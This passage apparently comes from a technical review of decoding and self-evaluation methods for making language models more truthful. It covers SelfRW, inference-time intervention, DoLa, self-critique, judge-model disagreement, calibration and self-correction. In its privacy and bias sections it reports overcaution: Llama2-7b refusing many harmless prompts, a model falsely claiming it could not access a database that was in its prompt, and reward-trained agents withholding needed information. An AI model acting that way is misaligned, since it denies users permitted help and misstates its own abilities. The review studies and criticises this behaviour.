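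This matters for SelfRW because Li and colleagues describe the email test in two ways. In the main text, the prompts try to extract addresses the model may have memorized in training, while in the appendix they already contain the address. A model that doesn't refuse will probably leak the address in the appendix version, but may invent one in the main-text version. The database test is clearer. For Qwen2.5 with SelfRW, the refusal detector counted 75% of replies as successes, and a direct search for the sensitive information counted 80%.

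A refusal can also be false. In the reply about Mia that SelfRW ranked above the leak, the model claimed it couldn't access or provide phone numbers from a database, although the database was in its prompt. This reply counts as a success in the test, but a truthful one would have said that the caller wasn't entitled to the number.

For the bias tests, the paper lists phrases that mark a satisfactory reply, such as "is subjective" and "is not fair". Simply matching these phrases could count a reply as neutral even if it called the question subjective and then picked a side.

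It is also debatable whether declining is the best response to a contested question. One preference question is whether the United Nations should have more authority or national sovereignty should come first. QCRI's *Preference*, which describes this test, treats refusing to choose as the correct response. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own or declines to engage with a political question without good reason. A reply that explains the arguments for both sides without choosing one would satisfy both standards, but SelfRW's test gives the same credit to a bare statement that an AI has no preferences.

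A high refusal rate may mean that a model is too cautious. Llama2-7b refused every request in *TrustLLM*'s version of the database test, but it also refused 57% of harmless prompts, according to TrustLLM's website. Li and colleagues checked for excessive caution with 500 ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a collection of conversations, and found no refusals with or without SelfRW.

This is weak evidence, because the prompts were unrelated to privacy or bias. The filter should do little on such prompts, and ranking can't select a refusal if none of the samples contains one. A harder test would use requests that resemble the sensitive ones but should be answered, such as a request for the published phone number of city hall's press office.

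In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) avoid rewarding excessive caution by counting omissions of information the task needs as well as leaks. A reply is "clean" if it has neither fault. Their test covers AI agents that write messages using a person's files and past conversations. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with two kinds of reward, one from a trained reward model and one from a judge model that could see people's comments on other replies to the same prompt.

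| Nemotron, 4 billion parameters | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Judge with people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The two rewards reduced leaks by almost the same amount, but the trained reward model did so partly by making the agent withhold more useful information. A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the trained model slightly ahead. Larger models face the same trade-off. When Tamber and colleagues added privacy instructions to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked less often (22.8% instead of 34.1%) but omitted needed information more often (16.5% instead of 10.8%). SelfRW might still handle this trade-off well, but its refusal rates don't show whether it does.

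### How well the copies represent trustworthy behavior

Li and colleagues built the copies using the first 100 privacy examples from each dataset, 200 stereotype examples and 20 preference questions, then tested on the remaining examples from the same datasets. The email requests all follow four templates, so the results mainly show that SelfRW works for new names in familiar requests. Building the copies from requests for bank details and testing them on requests for medical records would better test whether the method has captured a general tendency to protect privacy.

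Li and colleagues also use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a theorem about deciding which of two known probability distributions produced some data. Among tests with the same false-alarm rate, a test based on the ratio of the two probabilities detects the most true cases. From this, they conclude that their log-ratio is the most powerful test for telling trustworthy tokens from untrustworthy ones.

That follows only if the pruned copies match the true distributions of trustworthy and untrustworthy behavior. Li and colleagues call them "reasonable approximations", and the copies do differ from the original model in the expected directions. But pruning may also change a copy's style or fluency, and the score would then partly measure those changes.

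The lemma also applies to the probability ratio for the whole reply. In the example about the clerk, the cautious copy is 100 times as likely as the other to write the full refusal. SelfRW instead averages the two most extreme of the five token scores. This may work better on long replies, but the lemma doesn't show that it is optimal.

Li and colleagues did not test SelfRW on misinformation. SelfRW's two pruned copies of the model differ in caution but not in knowledge, so if the samples name both "Almaty" and "Astana" as the capital of Kazakhstan, there is no reason to expect the correct answer, "Astana", to score higher. Building the copies from examples of true answers would be harder, because true answers to different questions have little in common, while refusals share wording that SelfRW can detect.

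A pruned copy may still help with facts if it serves a different purpose. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) contrast a model with a pruned version of itself during decoding and report consistent gains in factuality with little overhead. Their pruned copy has to be worse at recalling facts, whereas SelfRW needs one that is more likely to reveal them.

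## A controlled test of the reported gains on instruction-tuned models

Many of the largest gains from decoding methods were on models that were usually wrong without them. LLaMA-7B, for example, gave true and informative answers to only 27% of TruthfulQA questions without DoLa. Instruction-tuned models start much higher, so Sun tested how much such methods still add. The study covers 15 methods, three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TriviaQA) and five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. The methods include DoLa, contrastive decoding, inference-time intervention and self-critique, but not RAIN, Token-Guard, Integrative Decoding, DeepConf or SelfRW.

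### Shifting activations and revising answers

Inference-time intervention changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used TruthfulQA questions paired with true and false answers to train a probe for each attention head. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true. The best probe was right 83% of the time on held-out pairs, while many others did no better than chance.

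They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For each, they took the direction $\theta$ from the average output on false answers to the average on true ones. At every step of decoding, the head's output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outputs along that direction and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 15. The shift is the same for every token, so it adds almost no computation. Because the method trains probes, Huang puts it in grade T2.

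The joint score for truth and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1% with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, and from 51.5% to 74.0% with Vicuna. Vicuna's truthfulness rose more, from 55.6% to 88.6%. Because the joint score is the product of the truthful and informative shares, Vicuna's informativeness must have fallen from about 93% to 84%.

Li and colleagues also took the directions from the benchmark they tested on, although they kept the test questions separate. With LLaMA-7B, putting a few example questions and answers in the prompt gave a joint score of 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention.

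In self-critique, the model answers the question, then receives its own answer with an instruction to find mistakes and write a revised version. This needs no access to internal states and roughly doubles the computation. Unlike RAIN, self-critique revises a finished answer instead of searching for a better continuation.

### Why each control is needed

A method that learns from examples may do well because it has seen the test questions. Sun trained TRACE-LD, a small network that adjusts a frozen model's logits, on 512 question-and-answer pairs from HaluEval that share no questions with TruthfulQA. This version scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding. An earlier version, whose training data included 27% of the test questions, had gained 7.5 points. But the two versions also generated their answers differently, and overlap gave no advantage in a separate test of a simpler adapter. The comparison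 is a reason to keep training and test questions separate, but it doesn't prove that overlap caused the earlier gain.

Simple baselines are needed because an elaborate method may improve results no more than changing the temperature does. On 100 questions, one run of TRACE-LD gained 1.0 point, but sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gained 2.0 points without training. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) similarly found that plain greedy decoding did better than the contrastive methods in models that describe images.

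To help separate real effects from luck in the choice of questions, Sun calculated confidence intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times and recalculating the difference between a method and greedy decoding each time. For TRACE-LD, the 95% interval ran from −13 to +5 points on the first 100 questions and from −4.9 to +1.1 on all 817.

These intervals don't cover variation between runs, so Sun also repeated evaluations. Greedy decoding scored 59%, 61% and 58% in three runs on the same 100 questions. A one-point gain on a set of that size is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

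The other two controls concern marking. A method can change the length of answers or how often the model declines to answer, which may affect marks without improving accuracy. Sun therefore analyzed such answers separately. Sun also had several judge models mark the same stored answers, since a gain that appears with only one judge may reflect that judge's biases.

### Results with Llama 3

The most complete results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The score is the percentage of answers that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model rates as both true and informative.

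| Method | Questions | Greedy | Method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |
| Chain of thought | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| Inference-time intervention, best of 4 settings | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |

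Among the methods in the table tested on all 817 questions, only self-critique had an interval that excluded zero, from +0.5 to +5.6. TRACE-LD did best of the three learned adapters, and the other two lost 4 and 10 points on smaller sets. But TRACE-LD mostly changed the wrong words. It altered about 15% of the tokens in the answers Sun examined, and more than half of those were function words such as "the" and "of".

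Chain of thought, which only changes the prompt, had by far the largest gain in the table. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since a concise version limited to 64 tokens scored 75.0% with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones. A prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker and consider common misconceptions gained 19.1 points on all 817 questions. Sun left this prompt out of the main comparison because it gives the model a hint on TruthfulQA.

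Self-critique may work just as well without the criticism. On 200 questions, asking the model to criticize and revise its answer raised the score to 73.5%, and so did asking it to rewrite the answer without criticism. The wording of the prompt mattered more, as the one Sun used for the full benchmark scored only 65.5% on the same questions.

The other benchmarks gave similar results for Llama 3. TRACE-LD lost 5.8 points on HaluEval, with an interval that excluded zero, and 1.4 points on TriviaQA. Chain of thought gained 5.6 points on TriviaQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, Sun's logs show that chain of thought gained 16 points on TriviaQA but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 76.1% to 75.5%. The logs don't fully record how many questions these figures cover.

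### Changing the judge

Sun then had two other models, Qwen-235B and GPT-6 Astra, mark the same greedy answers. The score was 61.1% with the original Llama judge, 50.6% with Qwen and 39.4% with Astra. Astra's overall mark matched Llama's for only 68% of the answers from greedy decoding and TRACE-LD.

Self-critique went from a gain to a loss, which matters more than an equal drop across all methods would. The last two columns separate revisions shorter than the original answer from longer ones. All changes are in percentage points.

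| Judge | Greedy | Revised | Change | Shorter revisions | Longer revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | −1.0 | +7.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +1.6 | +4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | 0.0 | −7.4 |

(Qwen marked the greedy answers again for this comparison, which is why its score is 50.9% here and not 50.6%.)

Almost all of the judges' disagreement was about the 408 longer revisions, and most of it was over whether those answers were true, not whether they were informative. On the 382 shorter revisions, Sun found no clear effect under any judge.

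The revisions were longer partly because the model could use up to 256 tokens for them, but only 128 for its first answer. These limits cut off 595 of the 817 first answers mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Some of self-critique's apparent benefit may therefore have come from finishing the answer. A fairer test would give greedy decoding 256 tokens as well.

A longer answer also contains more claims that could be false. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with three claims is entirely true 73% of the time, and one with six claims only 53%. A strict judge that rejects an answer for any false claim would penalize longer revisions, while a more lenient judge might reward them for being complete. Sun suggests this as a possible explanation but did not test it. Without human marks, we can't tell whether Llama or Astra was more accurate.

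Even the same judge can give inconsistent results. When the Llama judge marked the greedy and TRACE-LD answers a second time, TRACE-LD went from 2.0 points below greedy to 1.0 point above it. In another test, the score for the same 100 answers varied between 76% and 83% depending on the wording of the judge's prompt. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also found that a judge model's marks can change with its prompt.

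Judge models are more reliable when there is a short correct answer to compare with. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) had three leading models mark answers to TriviaQA questions. All three gave the same mark to about 98% of the answers, and human markers agreed with one of the models 99% of the time. Advice is harder to mark. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) had five judges check replies from two models acting as dental hygiene coaches. The share of replies flagged as hallucinations ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and the coaching model. TruthfulQA's open-ended answers are more like this advice, since they can mix true and false claims.

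This is not a reason to return to word overlap. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures of hallucination with human labels. GPT-4 agreed with people best on average, but its agreement varied across datasets. A judge model may be the best automatic measure available and still be too inconsistent to show whether a three-point difference is real.

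### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A method can reduce the number of false answers by making the model decline more often. To detect this, Huang separates coverage, the share of questions the model answers, from the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{errors per question asked} = \text{coverage} \times \text{error rate among answers}$$

The invented figures below show four ways a model could respond to 100 questions.

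| Decoding rule | Declined | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 54 | 36 | 90% | 40% |
| Declines more, at random | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| Declines more, mostly when wrong | 50 | 42 | 8 | 50% | 16% |
| Corrects some errors | 10 | 70 | 20 | 90% | 22% |

The second and fourth rules both reduce the number of wrong answers from 36 to 20. But the second does so only by answering fewer questions and loses 24 right answers, while the fourth gains 16 right answers. Reporting only the number of errors would hide these differences. The third rule has the fewest errors and could be the best choice where a false answer is dangerous.

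The joint TruthfulQA score has the opposite weakness, because a refusal counts the same as a false answer. This matters for contrastive decoding in Sun's study. It lost 2 points on the joint score, but the rest of its results look very different:

| Share of answers, 100 questions | Greedy | Contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative | 59% | 57% |
| True but uninformative | 7% | 36% |
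| Informative but false | 10% | 4% |
| Neither | 24% | 3% |

False answers fell from 34% to 7%, while the share of true and informative answers hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from replacing false, uninformative answers with true, uninformative ones. This doesn't make the model more knowledgeable, but someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements would probably prefer contrastive decoding here, despite its lower joint score. When Sun raised the contrast weight from 0.1 to 2.0, informativeness fell from 76% to 42% and truthfulness showed no clear trend.

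### The case for the older methods

DoLa and inference-time intervention were promising on the models available in 2023. A base model often continues a question with a common misconception even when it has learned the correct answer, so a different decoding method could help. Sun does not dispute the original gains but suggests, without testing the explanation, that instruction tuning may already provide much of the same benefit.

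The new results for these methods are also weak evidence of harm. DoLa lost 1.0 point, or two questions out of 200, and inference-time intervention lost 2.0 points, or two questions out of 100. Sun doesn't report intervals for either, but TRACE-LD's interval on 200 questions ran from −9 to +10 points, so samples of this size can easily miss a modest gain. They provide stronger evidence against a repeat of the largest original gains, such as the 33 points for Alpaca.

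Sun reimplemented DoLa because the official code doesn't support Llama 3. For inference-time intervention, Sun tried strengths from 0.5 to 5, while the original used 15. If the two versions measure strength in the same way, the intervention may have been too weak to have much effect. In the logs, TRACE-LD scored 80.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 76.1% for greedy decoding, but there is no reliable record of the number of questions.

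Sun could not recover the chain-of-thought answers, so Qwen and Astra never graded them. A 12-point gain is less likely to disappear than a 3-point one, but Astra's grades on other answers differed so much from Llama's that the size of the gain remains uncertain.

### Other tests of DoLa

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models using multiple-choice questions, which need no judge model. On the simplest TruthfulQA measure, which checks whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 26% to 32% and Pythia from 23% to 26%. It improved none of the other eight models, and it lowered the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 from 44% to 39%. These results use the best settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

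They also found a mistake in DoLa's original multiple-choice scoring, which added up raw contrastive scores as if they were log-probabilities. This can favor answers of a certain length. Fixing it reduced LLaMA-7B's score with DoLa from 64% to 52% on a measure of how much probability goes to correct options. The gain over ordinary decoding, which scored 41%, was still substantial but less than half as large. The mistake doesn't affect the open-ended results.

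Da Silva and colleagues suggest that DoLa fails on newer models because right and wrong answers become probable at the same layer, which leaves little useful contrast with an earlier layer. The models in this test appear to be mostly base models, so instruction tuning can't be the whole reason DoLa's advantage has disappeared. Some other change in how developers build or train models must also matter, but the researchers could not identify it.

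Tests by developers of rival methods mostly agree. DoLa barely helped the six instruction-tuned models that Cheng and colleagues used to test Integrative Decoding. However, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports steady multiple-choice gains on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B with a different way of choosing which layer to contrast. DoLa's weak results may therefore be due more to its rule for selecting the layer than to contrasting layers in general.

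DoLa also did well in *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often models corrected a false claim contained in an ordinary writing task. It raised the correction rate from 39.6% to 50.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from zero to 34.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. The Qwen result is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the 134 prompts from cases where Qwen had failed, so its rate could only stay at zero or rise. The Llama gain, about 15 more corrections, is less affected by this selection and suggests that DoLa can still help when a model knows a fact but doesn't mention it.

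### Other tests of inference-time intervention

In the same experiment, inference-time intervention lowered Llama's correction rate to 20.1% and made its text more repetitive. It raised Qwen's rate to 12.7%, but telling Qwen to check facts raised it to 20.5%. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the intervention on TruthfulQA with a Llama 2 chat model and GPT-5.1 as the judge. Truthfulness rose from 56.4% to 57.6% and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%. Both this small gain and the small loss Sun found are far from the original results with Alpaca and Vicuna.

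*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible reason. Shifting a model's activations along a general direction for truth made its answers worse, while most directions specific to one kind of question helped. Even the helpful directions mainly strengthened answers that were already correct.

Prompting also has an advantage outside tests of truthfulness. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for controlling what models write about, found that methods that steer internal activations still performed far worse than prompting and fine-tuning.

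### A checklist for future tests

Sun turns the controls into seven requirements for anyone testing a truthfulness method:

1. Report any overlap between training and test questions.
2. Use judges from several model families, and report truthfulness and informativeness separately for each.
3. Mark the same answers with at least two versions of the judge's prompt.
4. Compare the method with simple temperature and top-p settings, using the same questions and token limits.
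5. Analyze answer length, refusals and comments such as "Here is the revised answer" separately.
6. Give confidence intervals for the difference on the same questions.
7. Repeat the evaluation, at least three times where possible, and report what varied.

Sun's own experiments don't meet all of these. Self-critique had twice the token limit of greedy decoding, and most methods had only one judge and at most 200 questions. Sun proposes repeating the self-critique test with equal limits. Human marks on the 408 longer revisions would also help, since they could show which judge was right and wouldn't require new answers.

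## Can a model's judgement of its own output guide sampling?

Most of the methods described so far depend on a signal from the model that generated the answer. RAIN uses the model's evaluation of its own output, DeepConf uses its token probabilities, and self-critique uses the mistakes it finds in its own answer. Self-critique gained or lost a few points depending on the judge. These signals can often identify the questions a model is likely to get wrong. Choosing the best of several answers to one question is harder, and in most tests models do only modestly better than chance. If a model has learned a misconception, its self-evaluation can make the choice worse.

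### Three properties of a confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of being right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

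Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and 70% of them are right, its ECE is 0.2.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still have zero discrimination, meaning it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer.

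The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 50%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to calibration measures because it depends only on the order of the scores, and models' stated confidence is often on the wrong scale.

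However, AUROC usually compares answers to different questions. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, the score is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of each its AUROC is 95%. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so it can't help a decoder choose among them.

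Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measure within-question discrimination, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question only:

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_q \sum_{y^+}\sum_{y^-} \mathbf{1}\big[c(y^+) > c(y^-)\big]$$

where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are right and wrong answers to question $q$, $c$ is the confidence score and $M$ is the number of pairs. Best-of-N sampling depends on this property alone. Improving calibration by rescaling every score with the same increasing function never changes which candidate wins. If a model gives "Almaty" 0.9 and "Astana" 0.8 as the capital of Kazakhstan, a correction might learn that these scores really mean 0.6 and 0.5. The model would be less overconfident, but best-of-N would still return "Almaty".

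Rescaling confidence scores can change the result of a weighted vote, because the vote adds the scores for each answer. Suppose one sample answers 623 with a confidence of 0.9 and two answer 627 with 0.5 each. The answer 627 wins by 1.0 to 0.9. Squaring the scores keeps the three samples in the same order, but 623 then wins by 0.81 to 0.50.

Calibration matters more when a model has to decide whether to answer. If its confidence score is calibrated, a developer who can tolerate at most 10% errors can have the model decline whenever its confidence is below 90%. The same threshold lets through too many errors if the score is overconfident.

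Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, affects how many right answers the developer loses. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC, a measure of discrimination, of 71%. Reducing errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 85%, the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only when AUROC reached 95%. AUROC was typically between 70% and 85% in the studies of factual questions they reviewed.

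Choosing a threshold also requires reliable marks. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used automatic marks to rescale the confidence that two models stated. People then marked 141 of the answers. At a threshold of 0.5, the rescaled scores accepted 28 fewer correct answers per 100 than the original scores and rejected only 3 more wrong answers. This is likely because the automatic marks required an exact match with the reference, which makes a model look less accurate than it is.

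### When a check helps and when it hurts

The effect of a self-check depends on how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. The table compares two invented cases. In the first, the model usually answers correctly and its check is moderately good. In the second, the model has learned a misconception, and its check makes the same error.

| | Ordinary question | Shared misconception |
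|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60% | 10% |
| Right answers that pass | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 40% | 90% |
| Right and passed, share of all answers | 48% | 3% |
| Wrong and passed, share of all answers | 16% | 81% |
| Right answers among those passed | 75% | 3.6% |

In the first case, 64% of answers pass, and 48 out of 64 is 75%. In the second, 84% pass, but only 3 out of 84 are right. The general rule is easiest to see in odds:

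$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{after the check} = \frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{before} \times \frac{\text{pass rate of right answers}}{\text{pass rate of wrong answers}}$$

The ordinary check doubles the odds of a right answer, from 3:2 to 3:1. The check affected by the same misconception divides them by three, from 1:9 to 1:27. A second check would multiply the odds by the same factor again if it were independent of the first, but that is unlikely when the same model does both.

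Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some questions falls. Suppose 90% of questions are of the first kind and 10% are of the second, and the decoder samples until an answer passes. Overall accuracy rises from 55% to 68%, but answers to the second kind become even less reliable. Questions of the second kind are common enough to matter, as Ding found with GPT-4.1's answers to difficult science questions.

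### Asking whether an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, provided the best-known early evidence for self-evaluation. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and a word-prediction task. They sampled an answer, asked the same model whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "True" as the score.

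With the largest model, answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. The check worked best after 20 worked examples. Without any, most scores were close to 50% and calibration was poor. Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them. This clearly improved its judgement of short answers but helped less with programs and word problems.

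They also found that models of every size could classify a small model's answers as correct or incorrect more easily than a large model's. This is one reason self-evaluation is difficult. A capable model's errors are often plausible, and the model that generated them had already assigned them enough probability to be sampled.

These results mostly concern differences between questions. Kadavath and colleagues drew one answer per question, kept the questions whose answer scored above 50%, and compared accuracy before and after this filtering. Accuracy would also have risen if the score reflected only how easy each question was.

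*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured the two abilities separately. Google's PaLM 2 wrote four answers to each TruthfulQA question. One method listed them as options in a multiple-choice question, and another asked about each answer on its own. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model marked the results.

| Score | Accuracy of the chosen answer | AUROC between questions |
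|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 48.2% | 39.8% |
| Probability, adjusted for length | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Multiple choice | 58.3% | 53.2% |
| Separate yes-or-no checks | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Multiple choice, then a check, with "none of the above" | 58.1% | 75.3% |

Asking the model to judge its answers was clearly better than using their probability. The multiple-choice score was good for choosing an answer but poor for deciding when to decline, because if two of the four answers are true, the model divides its probability between them and its confidence looks low on a question it can answer well.

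The main comparison doesn't include a random choice among the four answers. Some of the gain may therefore reflect how poorly probability picks out truthful answers on TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions are often the most probable answers. The results were also weaker with GPT-3, where separate checks chose a truthful answer 67.8% of the time, compared with 67.2% for probability. The checks' AUROC between questions was 48.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

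More recent open models are better at distinguishing questions they answered correctly from those they got wrong. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters whether their answers were correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The resulting confidence scores had AUROCs of 75% to 86% on TriviaQA and 69% to 80% on GSM8K math problems. Retrieving documents only when the model lacked confidence gave 95% of the possible gain in accuracy on TriviaQA with 58% of the retrievals.

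It also helps to ask for the model's confidence after it has answered. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC in mathematics was 50% when it stated its confidence before solving a problem and 79% when it did so afterwards. The gains were modest for factual recall, where the model has less intermediate work to examine.

A model seems to have some ability to judge its own output before it learns to follow instructions. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model a few examples and had it predict how GPT-5.4 would rate its answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. Its predictions were well above chance on three benchmarks. Training with only 160 different examples raised the agreement score from 0.70 to 0.75 on one benchmark and from about 0.51 to 0.61 on the other two,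 while the quality of the answers barely changed.

This supports the idea that training can bring out an existing ability, but the target was a judge's opinion rather than the truth. The agreement score measures how close the predictions are to the judge's ratings, so a model can score fairly well by predicting ratings near the typical one. The score doesn't show how well the model would rank several answers to the same prompt.

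### Choosing between answers to the same question

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested within-question discrimination with nine instruction-tuned models of 2 to 123 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 solutions to every problem in four sets of math and reasoning questions. The researchers then compared majority voting with confidence-weighted voting, using four sources of confidence.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error after rescaling | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
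|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the solution | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of "correct" when asked | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The score that best distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question saved the most samples, and the best-calibrated score saved the fewest. When votes were weighted by the first score, 10 samples gave the same accuracy as an ordinary vote over 18.6. With equal numbers of samples, the weighting raised accuracy by about 1%. On its own, the score would pick the right answer over a wrong one only 62% of the time, but it could still help because the result depended mostly on how many samples agreed.

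Reading a model's internal states gives similar results on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer will be correct. The probe uses the hidden state after the model's reasoning, just before the final answer. The paper then tests the probe on ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from four benchmarks.

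The probe gave much better confidence estimates than the model's own statements. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions the probe had not trained on, it reduced Qwen3-14B's calibration error from 0.529 to 0.014 and raised AUROC from 81% to 91%. But within-question discrimination, the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, was only 65% for Qwen and 64% for Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model. Selecting the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote, and both were far less accurate than a perfect selector.

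The probe can make a model's stated confidence more accurate without finding the right answer. In one published example, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85%. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe lowered the confidence to 66%, which is better but still implies that York is probably right. A probe that reads the state after the final answer might distinguish right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, since the classifiers Guo and colleagues trained for DSVD improved greatly once they had the answer.

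In *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state their confidence in the choice. Three judge models set the reference choice by majority vote. The eleven smallest models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, agreed with that choice 50% to 62% of the time.

Across all 13 models and four benchmarks, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher for right choices than for wrong ones. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, it was higher for the wrong choices.

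These figures probably understate what the models could do. The reference choice may be close to arbitrary when both solutions are correct or both are wrong, and the judges were unanimous on only 53% to 75% of the pairs. Noise in the reference choices pulls agreement toward 50% and the confidence gap toward zero. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest open one had 32 billion parameters.

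However, the study also shows that calibration can be misleading. JiuZhang3.0-7B had the best overall calibration, with an ECE of 0.199, but agreed with the judges only 52% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a worse ECE of 0.260 but scored 11 times as high as JiuZhang3.0-7B on a measure that requires both accurate choices and accurate confidence within each subject.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

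Self-correction is harder than selection because the model must notice an error and also replace it with something better. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-correction usually made answers worse. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and then answered again. One version of the test used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

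| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, with answer key | One round, without key | Two rounds, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Some earlier studies reported large gains because they used the answer key, which prevents the model from changing a right answer. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed a new option each time the key showed its answer was wrong, two rounds would have raised its accuracy to about 88%. Reaching the reported 89.7% therefore requires hardly any ability to find errors.

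Without the key, a review can do harm as well as good:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)f - ah$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and $h$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. With GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, fixing half of all errors would gain 2.25 points. Spoiling just 2.4% of the right answers would cancel that gain. A more accurate model therefore needs a more reliable check for self-correction to pay off.

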